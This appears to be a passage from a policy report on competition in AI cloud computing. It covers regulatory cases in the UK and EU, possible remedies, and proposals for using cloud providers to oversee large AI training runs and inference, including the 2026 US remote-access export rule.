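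Profits on AI chips are harder to judge because they depend on how long the chips last. Suppose a company buys $60 billion of chips that bring in $17 billion a year after running costs. If the chips last six years, depreciation is $10 billion a year, which leaves a profit of $7 billion. The chips' average value in the accounts is $30 billion, so the return is 23%. If they last four years, depreciation is $15 billion a year, profit is $2 billion and the return is 7%. With a cost of capital of 8%, the business earns well above that cost in the first case and slightly below it in the second.

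The CMA also found that less than 1% of customers switch provider each year. Many customers told it that the costs of switching or using several clouds outweigh the benefits, though low switching can also reflect satisfaction.

Customers can move inference more easily than most cloud work. If an application sends text to an open-weight model, they can often switch it to another host with a small code edit and some testing. During a shortage, though, they also need to find a host with available chips.

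### Advantages that come from efficiency

Large providers would have lower costs even if they did nothing to hold on to customers. The table shows the rough size of three of their advantages, based on estimates from earlier sections.

| Advantage | Large provider | Small rival | Large provider's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper capital | 8% interest, $4.98 per chip-hour | 13% interest, $5.72 | 13% |
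| Pooled demand | Chips 83% busy | Chips 78% busy | 6% |
| Own chips | $1.03 per chip-hour | $1.21 as an outside buyer | 15% |

If one company had all three advantages in full, its small rival would pay about 44% more for each token. That total is only an illustration because it combines figures from different chips. Most providers lack one of the advantages. Microsoft, for example, makes relatively few chips of its own. A neocloud with a long contract from a reliable customer can also borrow more cheaply.

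Scale can harm competition even when it lowers costs. The CMA found that heavy investment by the largest providers can benefit customers but may also deter new entrants, who would have to spend large sums that they couldn't recover if they failed. Market power may also partly explain why the largest providers can raise capital cheaply, since lenders charge less when a borrower's customers are unlikely to leave. But a remedy that removed these advantages could raise the cost of tokens, so authorities usually look first at conduct.

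### Practices that lock customers in

**Fees for moving data.** Cloud companies have traditionally charged egress fees when customers move data out. The CMA found that these fees discourage switching, especially for small customers and those with a lot of stored data.

Data transfer fees barely matter for text. A token takes up about four bytes, so a trillion tokens take up about 4,000 gigabytes. At an assumed fee of 5 cents a gigabyte, moving them costs $200, while buying them at the common Kimi K3 price costs $1.13 million. But images and video take up far more space than text, and moving a company's archive of a million gigabytes would cost $50,000. If the company's AI agents need to search that archive constantly, it has a reason to run them on the cloud where the data already is.

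**Committed-spend discounts.** Many large customers promise to spend a minimum amount in return for lower prices. Suppose a company gets 10% off everything if it uses at least $9 million of services at list prices. It uses $10 million, so it pays $9 million. If it moves $2 million of inference to a neocloud, it loses the discount and pays the full $8 million for the rest. For the customer to save money, the neocloud must charge less than $1 million for the inference, half the list price.

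The CMA nevertheless found that these agreements don't harm competition in their current form, because rivals can still compete with them profitably. The growth of inference should make that easier. If inference made up $5 million of the company's $10 million, a neocloud could charge up to $4 million for it, which is only 20% off the list price. Providers also often give new customers free usage, known as cloud credits. The CMA found no present harm from these credits but said this could change if they grew.

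**Software licensing.** Microsoft sells software such as Windows Server and the SQL Server database to customers of its own cloud, Azure, and to rival clouds. The CMA found that AWS and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for a product than Azure customers do. If AWS pays $100 for software that costs an Azure customer $80, it has to charge $20 less than Azure for computing to match Azure's total price, even if it resells the software at no profit.

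This is the clearest case of conduct that harms rivals, because the price difference doesn't reflect any advantage in running data centres. It affects inference mostly indirectly. Language models generally run on Linux and don't need these products, but the documents and databases that companies want the models to use often depend on them.

**Proprietary features.** Each cloud has its own interfaces and access controls, so staff who know one cloud can't easily run another. The CMA counts these differences among the technical barriers to switching. AI adds new barriers. A company that has adapted a closed model to its work can take its training examples to another provider but usually not the adapted weights. A developer that has tuned software for Trainium faces the porting work described earlier.

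Proprietary features can also be useful products, which makes them harder to regulate than a fee. AI may eventually make switching clouds easier. The CMA expects coding agents to cut some of the work of moving, and both AWS and Microsoft now support common standards for connecting agents to their services.

### Stakes in AI developers

Cloud companies' investments in AI developers raise separate questions about competition, because the developer is at once a customer, a supplier of models and sometimes a rival. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received equity, shares of revenue and some rights over the developers' decisions, and the developers had agreed to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' clouds.

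When a cloud company invests in an AI developer that agrees to spend part of the money on the company's chips, the stake costs the company less than it would cost an ordinary investor. Suppose the company invests $10 billion and the developer spends $8 billion of that on chips that cost the company $5 billion to provide. The company makes $3 billion in profit, so the net cost of its stake is $7 billion. The developer gets chips it might not have been able to afford otherwise, but rival clouds can't compete for the $8 billion.

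FTC staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, raise the partners' switching costs, and give cloud companies sensitive information about the developers' technology and business. The report didn't find that any company had broken the law. In March 2025, the CMA decided it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under UK merger rules, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but hadn't gained control of it.

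A cloud company's stake in a model developer can also weaken competition between their models. If the company owns 25% of the developer and its own model takes a customer worth $100 in profit from the developer, the company gains $100 but its stake loses $25, so it has less reason to cut its prices. Microsoft has still replaced OpenAI models in some of its products, which suggests that the remaining incentive can be enough to make a company compete.

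Exclusive access to chips has become less of a concern since the FTC report. OpenAI now buys from several of Microsoft's rivals, and Anthropic rents from SpaceX, a competitor. The financial ties remain, and the Commission's June 2026 findings suggest that partnerships still influence which cloud ordinary businesses choose.

### What the authorities have decided

No authority has yet ordered a cloud company to lower its prices for inference or to sell part of its business. The table is current as of 9 December 2026.

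| Case | Decided so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| UK cloud services | Competition isn't working well; AWS and Microsoft have made voluntary changes | Progress update in spring 2027 |
| UK, Microsoft's business software | CMA proposes special status for Microsoft | Final decision by 13 February 2027 |
| EU Digital Markets Act | AWS and Azure are gatekeepers | Compliance by June 2027 |
| EU Data Act | Switching charges limited to cost | No switching charges from 12 January 2027 |

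**The UK.** The CMA's 2025 decision recommended investigating whether to give AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. In March 2026, the CMA's board chose not to open those investigations yet. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists the changes the companies offered instead. UK customers leaving even a single service would have at least 180 days to move their data out for free. The companies would also charge no more than cost for data moved between clouds in everyday use, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and Google's.

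Kip Meek, who chaired the original investigation, called this approach "perfectly sensible and pragmatic", according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. But Mark Boost, head of the smaller British cloud company Civo, said in IT Pro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* that voluntary arrangements "will not provide real impact". Civo competes with Amazon and Microsoft, but the CMA also said it remained to be seen how well the changes would work.

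On 16 October 2026, the CMA reported that AWS and Microsoft had made switching easier but had more to do. It wants customers to be able to manage logins across clouds and move systems between them with fewer obstacles (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). In November, the CMA sent developers a questionnaire about these problems (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026). It is keeping a full cloud investigation under review (Reuters, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*, 2026).

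The same day, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. This separate case covers Windows, Office, security tools, server software and databases, and would not designate Azure. It could still affect the cloud market, because the CMA wants to examine what Microsoft charges rival clouds for its software, a problem on which it had seen no material progress since 2025. The CMA will also check whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. Microsoft says all its products, including Copilot, work with those of other companies. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets the February deadline.

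The EU's **Digital Markets Act** sets duties for "gatekeepers", large digital services that businesses depend on to reach their customers. A service normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and its owner is large enough. Cloud services have not met these thresholds because a bank that runs its app on AWS counts as one customer, however many people use the app.

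The Commission can also designate a service that falls below the thresholds, as it did with AWS and Azure on 8 December 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, they are the two largest clouds in the EU, and their proprietary features make it hard for businesses to leave. The decision doesn't mean that either company has broken competition law. *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft objects that the Commission ignored Google Cloud's growing power.

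It isn't yet clear how much the designation will change. Kirkwood explains that gatekeepers must let customers switch between software services on their platforms and move their data continuously and in real time, but that few of the law's other duties suit cloud services. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The Commission is still investigating whether the law's duties work for cloud computing. According to Slaughter and May's *Competition Regulatory Newsletter* (2026), that investigation is expected to last 18 months from November 2025, so it should end in May 2027, just before the two companies have to comply.

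The EU's **Data Act** applies to cloud providers generally, not only to gatekeepers. It has given customers a right to switch providers since September 2025, and from 12 January 2027 providers can't charge them for switching. Providers can still charge the cost of moving data when a customer uses two clouds side by side. They can also charge penalties for ending a fixed contract early, which matters more for AI because free data transfers do little to help a start-up leave if it has reserved chips for three years. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) also points out that moving the application is still the hard part.

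### The case that competition works

Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) argues that the cloud market is "intensely competitive". It points to large investments by Amazon, Google, Oracle and the neoclouds, and notes that Google grew faster than Amazon or Microsoft in the last quarter of 2025.

Faster growth by a smaller company puts pressure on the leaders, but it can take years to change their ranking. Suppose Google has half the sales of AWS and grows 40% a year while AWS grows 25%. Google would need about six years to catch up, and in the first year AWS would still add more sales than Google.

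The fall in token prices doesn't by itself show that the market is competitive, even though a given level of AI ability has become about 13 times cheaper each year, because a monopolist also cuts its prices when its costs fall. Suppose a monopolist always charges twice its cost, and competing firms charge exactly their cost. If the cost of a million tokens falls from $1.00 to 10 cents, the monopolist's price falls from $2.00 to 20 cents and the competitors' price falls from $1.00 to 10 cents. Both prices fall tenfold, so authorities also need to look at margins.

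Margins differ between kinds of token. The sharp rise in Anthropic's estimated margin on inference suggests that customers don't see other models as perfect substitutes for Claude. This is a sign of market power among model developers rather than cloud companies, and the margin also has to pay for training. Open-weight models have more sellers. Kimi K3 had 21 hosts, and a customer could save two thirds by moving from the most expensive to the cheapest. Hosting open-weight models is probably the most competitive part of the market, as long as developers keep releasing good ones.

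Neoclouds show that new companies can enter the market for chip rental. CoreWeave grew from nothing to about 4% of the world's AI computing power. Yet the hyperscalers' share rose while neoclouds were expanding. Microsoft also rents some of the neoclouds' chips for its own customers, and in those deals the neocloud adds to supply without competing for the final customer.

The largest AI developers can use several clouds. OpenAI and Anthropic have engineers who can adapt models to different chips, and their orders are large enough for suppliers to build data centres for them. Most businesses have neither. The CMA found that small and medium-sized customers rarely use more than one cloud, and that large customers using several still spend most of their money with a main provider.

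By selling TPUs to outsiders, Google gives chip buyers an alternative to Nvidia and could let other clouds share one of its cost advantages. So far this has helped competition between chipmakers more than between clouds. The best-known buyer is Anthropic, in which Google owns a stake. A cloud that buys TPUs from Google also depends on a competitor for its next generation of hardware.

This evidence suggests that competition is strong for open-weight tokens and, apart from the shortage, reasonably strong for large chip contracts. It is weakest for AI services that depend on data and software a company already keeps in one cloud. These services could become a larger share of inference as more businesses connect agents to their internal systems.

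### What each remedy would do

Remedies that help new companies enter don't necessarily make tokens cheaper.

| Remedy | Effect on cost per token | Effect on entry |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rules | Very small | Helps rivals win existing customers |
| Equal access | Small for chips, possibly larger for software | Helps rivals that need a large provider's products |
| Separation of businesses | Could raise it | Could help a lot, but slowly |
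| Public supply | Depends on how busy the chips are | Helps researchers and small developers |

**Switching rules** remove switching fees and require providers to make data and applications easier to move. They are cheap to apply and preserve the advantages of scale. The $200 example shows that the direct saving for text inference is tiny. The larger benefit would come from providers cutting prices to keep customers who could now leave. Customers can leave only if rivals have spare capacity, so the rules should work better once the shortage ends. The rules don't help a new cloud company raise the money for a data centre.

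**Equal access** would require a large provider to treat outsiders no worse than its own businesses. In the earlier example, where a cloud company receives 10,000 chips late, outside customers without long contracts got 5,000 chips instead of 15,000 because the company served its own products and research first. If it had to cut all three groups by the same percentage, each would lose 20% and these customers would get 12,000. The cost of a token wouldn't change, but the company's own products would get fewer chips.

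Equal access to software would mean that Microsoft charged rival clouds no more than it charges Azure customers. That would remove a cost unrelated to efficiency, and the CMA could impose such a rule if it designates Microsoft. The case for equal access to chips is weaker. If Google had to sell Ironwood at its own cost, an outside buyer would save about 15%, but Google would have little reason to design its next chip for anyone but itself.

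**Separation** would split cloud services from chip design, software or AI models. A cloud company without AI models would have none of its own to favour and wouldn't gain from a developer's losses. But if Google's cloud had to buy TPUs from an independent company at the outside price, its hourly cost would rise by about 17%, and so would the cost of each token, unless competition reduced the chipmaker's margin.

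Splitting one large fleet into several would require few extra chips. By the square-root rule, a load that keeps 10,000 chips busy needs 10,200 chips in one fleet and about 10,630 in ten equal fleets, or 4% more. For a fleet of a million chips, the percentage increase would be smaller. The main drawbacks of a split would be years of litigation, the loss of shared engineering, and higher interest rates if lenders saw the new companies as riskier.

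**Public supply** means a government builds computing capacity or pays others to build it. A government can often borrow more cheaply than a company. At 4% interest instead of 8%, the earlier estimate for a Rubin chip-hour falls from $4.98 to about $4.43. Low use can easily cancel this saving. If a private fleet is 60% busy, the public one has to be at least 53% busy to match its cost per token, and a service that researchers use mainly before deadlines could fall well short of that. A public service that sold tokens below cost could also take customers from the small private clouds that governments want to encourage.

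A government could instead give those clouds long contracts. Smaller providers told UK authorities that public procurement was a barrier, and some said contracts weren't fairly put out to tender, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*. A contract that lowered a small cloud's interest rate from 13% to 8% would cut its hourly cost by 13%, without the government running any chips. Such contracts could also reduce the harm from outages like Microsoft's on 12–14 November 2026, which disrupted government services, hospitals and schools, but only if public bodies kept their systems ready to run on a second provider.

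## Using cloud providers to oversee AI development

Cloud providers decide who gets scarce chips, and they keep detailed records of how customers use them. Some researchers think governments should use cloud providers to oversee AI. A provider could find out which customers are training very large models, tell a regulator, and cut a customer off if the regulator ordered it. This would work much better for training than for inference, and only a small part of it is law.

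### Why chips might be a good point of control

A government could try to oversee AI through its data, algorithms, engineers or computing power ("compute"). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to control because it can be detected, withheld from particular users and measured, and because only a few firms make the chips.

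The largest AI data centres have become much harder to hide because they draw more power. Sastry and colleagues' example of a large system was 20,000 H100s drawing about 25 megawatts, while a one-gigawatt site draws 40 times as much. But a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show what runs inside it, and some chips disappear before they reach a known site. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the number smuggled to China is more than five times its lowest.

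Compute is excludable because a chip's owner can cut a user off, whereas nobody can take back a file that people have already copied. But cutting a user off achieves less when the model has open weights. Kimi K3, for example, had 21 hosts in 2026, so a customer refused by one could try the other 20.

Chips are also easy to count, and their makers publish their speeds. A provider knows exactly what it owns, but outsiders know much less. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing power, for example, spans a wide range.

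The supply chain is still most concentrated in manufacturing. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Chip design has become less concentrated since Google began selling TPUs to outsiders. A regulator could still track chips from the factory, but would have to count chips from several designers. Export controls also give the countries they target a strong reason to build their own supply chains.

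All four reasons matter only if capable models need a lot of compute, and the compute needed for a given level of ability falls each year. If it falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two years, and a rule with a fixed threshold would miss it. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, so regulators can keep watching the frontier. That works if the main danger comes from whichever model is best, but not if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, because a model that can help design a pathogen doesn't become safer when a better one appears. Some specialised models, such as the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2, also need far less compute than a leading general model.

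### Four roles for cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries for regulators, much as banks check their customers for money laundering. The proposal covers only customers with enough chips to build frontier models or deploy them widely. Providers would secure systems, keep records, verify what customers tell them and enforce the rules.

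Securing systems means protecting model weights and training data from theft. Providers already guard their buildings, separate customers' workloads and run firewalls. Heim and colleagues think these measures protect careful customers against most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not against hackers backed by a state. They suggest stricter standards for data centres that can train frontier models.

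Record keeping is the easiest role for providers because they need most of the information for billing anyway. After an incident, investigators could use the records to find out who trained or ran a model. Governments could use anonymous totals to see which parts of the economy lack computing power.

To verify a customer's claims, the provider has to compare them with its own records. If a developer says it is training ten small models, for example, the provider can check whether all the chips are exchanging data as one large group. Before releasing enough chips for a very large run, the provider could also ask for proof that the developer has notified the government.

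Enforcement means refusing, slowing or stopping a customer's work. A provider can close an account immediately, but it can't block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues want governments to write formal rules for when a developer loses access, with a process for appeals.

### What a provider can see

A provider can learn a lot without reading customers' data. The table starts with what the provider learns when a customer opens an account and ends with what it normally doesn't see.

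| Information | What it shows | Whether a customer can disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting | Yes, with false details or a front company |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | The most arithmetic the customer could have done | Hardly, because the bill depends on it |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Whether chips are working together, and roughly how hard | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
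| Activity of each chip and its memory | How much arithmetic the chips did | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, weights | What the model is and what it learns from | Providers don't normally look |

Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that they often already collect power, network and chip data to keep their systems running well. These data can show what kind of work a customer is doing. In a typical large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate, exchange data in a regular pattern and send little to the internet. A service that answers users has continuous outside traffic that rises and falls during the day. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of its training generating answers.

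The provider can't learn from any of this what data a model is being trained on, what the customer wants the model for, or whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised. Confidential computing might eventually help verify the tests. Chips such as the H100 have a sealed area whose contents the provider can't read, and software running there could prove that a test took place without revealing anything else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that developers had yet to validate the technique fully in commercial use.

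Automatic classification also makes mistakes. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Suppose a provider used a classifier with a 5% error rate to look for ten reportable training runs among 10,000 jobs. It would find nine or ten of them but also flag about 500 other jobs. If the provider first used its billing records to narrow the search to the 100 largest jobs, it would flag only four or five by mistake. Its staff could then ask the flagged customers what they were doing.

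### Estimating the size of a training run

A provider can estimate the total arithmetic in a training run from the chips, the hours and the utilisation, which here means the share of their peak arithmetic that the chips actually perform:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Suppose a customer rents 50,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at full speed they would perform 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations in total. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶, which is above the 10²⁶ level at which the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report a training run.

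| What the provider knows | Size of the run, in units of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 50,000 H100s, 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation | 1.6 |
| The same chips and arithmetic, utilisation between 20% and 50% | 0.8–1.9 |
| The same chips and utilisation range, arithmetic at 16 or 8 bits | 0.8–3.9 |
| 30,000 H100s and 10,000 Ironwoods, same uncertainties, perhaps working on separate models | 0.5–4.1 |

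The fleet in the last row has about the same peak speed as 50,000 H100s, because each Ironwood counts as 2.3 H100s. The range is wider because the provider doesn't know whether the two groups of chips trained one model together. The low figure counts only the H100s, and the high figure counts both groups.

The provider can tell whether the run passed 10²⁶ only in the first row. It can narrow the range by measuring chip activity directly. Billing records alone give only an upper limit, but that is enough to rule out nearly every customer.

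The estimates are easy to get wrong. Heim and colleagues write that reaching 10²⁶ operations takes around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At 16-bit precision, those chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, so about 38,000 would be enough.

A developer could also split a run among providers. If it rented 50,000 H100s for 20 days from each of three providers in turn, at 40% utilisation, it would pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but each provider would have handled only about a third of the work. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording the rate of work as well as the total. Each provider could then calculate that the customer would reach the threshold in 58 days if it continued at the same rate.

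### Why inference is harder to oversee

Training thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train a model, but users can get better results from a finished model by using more computation when they run it. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 10% of attempts. If the user runs it 20 times and can recognise a correct answer, the chance of success rises to 88%. The training total hasn't changed, so the model stays on the same side of the threshold.

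Inference is also easy to divide, because each copy of a model can answer requests on its own, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips with fast links between them. A customer could split its requests evenly among ten hosts without losing speed. Sastry and colleagues add that developers can often compress a large model to run on weaker hardware, and that thieves could run stolen weights wherever they liked.

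Harmful work may also take far less computation than a training run. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, so it performs about 74 billion operations to generate each token. Generating 10 billion tokens would take 7.4 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold. At Kimi K3's common price, that many tokens would cost about $11,000.

Falling prices make such work even harder to notice. Suppose a regulator asks providers to check any customer who spends at least $1 million a month on tokens. If the price of a given level of ability falls 13-fold a year, the same work costs about $77,000 a month after one year and $5,900 after two. The regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but providers would soon be checking thousands of ordinary businesses.

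Providers can still identify very large deployments. Running a hundred thousand agents at once takes a lot of chips, and Sastry and colleagues think it would be useful to know who has the most inference capacity. For closed models, the company that sells the tokens can also look for misuse more easily than the owner of the chips, because it processes the prompts. A customer who rents chips to run an open-weight model doesn't buy tokens from anyone, so there is no seller to check the prompts.

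### What is law in late 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could often rent one in another country. Since 2009, the US government had held that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, narrowed that exception with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, although the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.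 A data centre that starts serving such companies later also needs a licence, and those already serving them have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

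The limit is low enough to cover inference as well as training. DeepSeek's whole service in February 2025 used an average of 1,814 H800s, which have the same peak arithmetic speed as H100s. Because the rule counts capacity, nobody has to estimate utilisation or decide what kind of work the chips are doing. However, a customer might stay under the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers, because data centres count together only if their owners have linked them to share work.

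| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for large-scale remote use of advanced chips, with customer checks | In force | Chip exporters and overseas data centres |
| Notifying the EU of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | In force under the AI Act | Developers |
| Reporting runs above 10²⁶ operations to the US government | Ended when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025 | Developers |
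| Identity checks on all foreign customers of US clouds | Proposed by the Commerce Department in 2024 | Cloud providers |
| Voluntary reports of suspected misuse by foreign adversaries | Bill introduced in June 2026 | Cloud providers |

The bill in the last row is the Cloud Security Act. Josh Gottheimer, one of its two sponsors in Congress, said China should not be able to get around export controls by "simply renting what they can't buy" (*US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026). The November rule also removed the Bureau of Industry and Security's earlier and broader *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The government never enforced that framework, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide.

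No measure in force requires cloud providers to report very large training runs by domestic customers. The full scheme that Heim and colleagues describe is therefore still a proposal. The part that exists serves to keep chips from foreign rivals rather than to check the safety of models.

### Objections and replies

Privacy is the most obvious concern. Records of chip use could reveal a developer's plans to competitors if they leaked, and governments could demand them for other purposes. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. They propose limiting the scheme to a few very large corporate customers and letting providers keep the records unless they suspect a violation or receive a legal order. This works well for training, where few customers can afford a reportable run. It works much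 less well for inference, because a threshold low enough to catch dangerous use would cover many customers.

Providers would also police their competitors and partners. Google rents chips to Anthropic, owns a stake in it and sells a rival model. Google could use a safety rule as an excuse to delay a competitor, or overlook a violation to protect its investment. Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections, whistleblower protection and possibly licences for the providers themselves. Sastry and colleagues would have regulators make decisions about access and providers only carry them out.

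These safeguards don't help when the developer and the provider are the same company. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI accounted for about half of the computing power that the five leading developers used in December 2025, and they probably ran most of their work on chips their own companies owned. No independent provider can check what they report about that work, so a regulator would have to inspect the data centres directly.

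Strict rules in one country could push work to another. Heim and colleagues propose international standards like those against money laundering, and mention the option of selling advanced chips only to countries that adopt them. The November rule already uses control over chips in this way. It applies to data centres abroad, and the US government has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls. This approach works only while buyers have no good alternative to chips made with US technology, and Heim and colleagues warn that it could damage the US chip industry.

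The most serious objection is that a few companies and officials would gain power over who may build AI. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that powerful firms could influence the rules to benefit themselves, and that governments could use the rules against opponents. But cloud companies already have much of this power. Microsoft decides which customers get new GPUs and doesn't have to give them a reason. Published criteria and a right of appeal could make such decisions less arbitrary, provided the government limits the rules to serious risks and doesn't use them to favor particular companies.

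### Whether spreading compute weakens oversight

Oversight through the cloud is simplest when a few companies own most of the chips, because a regulator then needs records only from them. Policies that give small clouds, universities and other countries more access to chips make oversight harder by spreading the chips among more owners. How much harder depends on the size of the new systems.

Isambard-AI, the UK's public research computer, would have to run continuously for about a year and a half to perform 10²⁶ operations, assuming 40% utilisation, so giving researchers more machines of that size creates almost no risk of a secret frontier run. One of the EU's proposed gigafactories, with 100,000 advanced chips, could perform the same number of operations in under two weeks, so it would need the same checks as a hyperscaler.

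Applying the same rules to every provider would solve much of the problem for training. If all providers identified their customers' real owners and reported large rentals to one authority, that authority could add up the parts of a training run split among several providers. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international register of AI chips, which would show where the chips were even if thousands of companies owned them. Oversight would then rely on the small number of chip manufacturers, and governments could encourage competition among cloud companies without losing track of the hardware.

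But the same rules cost small providers more per chip. Suppose compliance costs each provider $2 million a year. A cloud with a million chips would pay about 0.02 cents per chip-hour, while one with 1,000 chips would pay 23 cents, or 8% of the rent for an H100 in late November 2026. A regulator could exempt the smallest clouds to protect competition, but a hundred exempt clouds with 900 chips each would together have 90,000 chips. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train a frontier model on those chips, but a customer could easily use them to run thousands of copies of an open-weight model.
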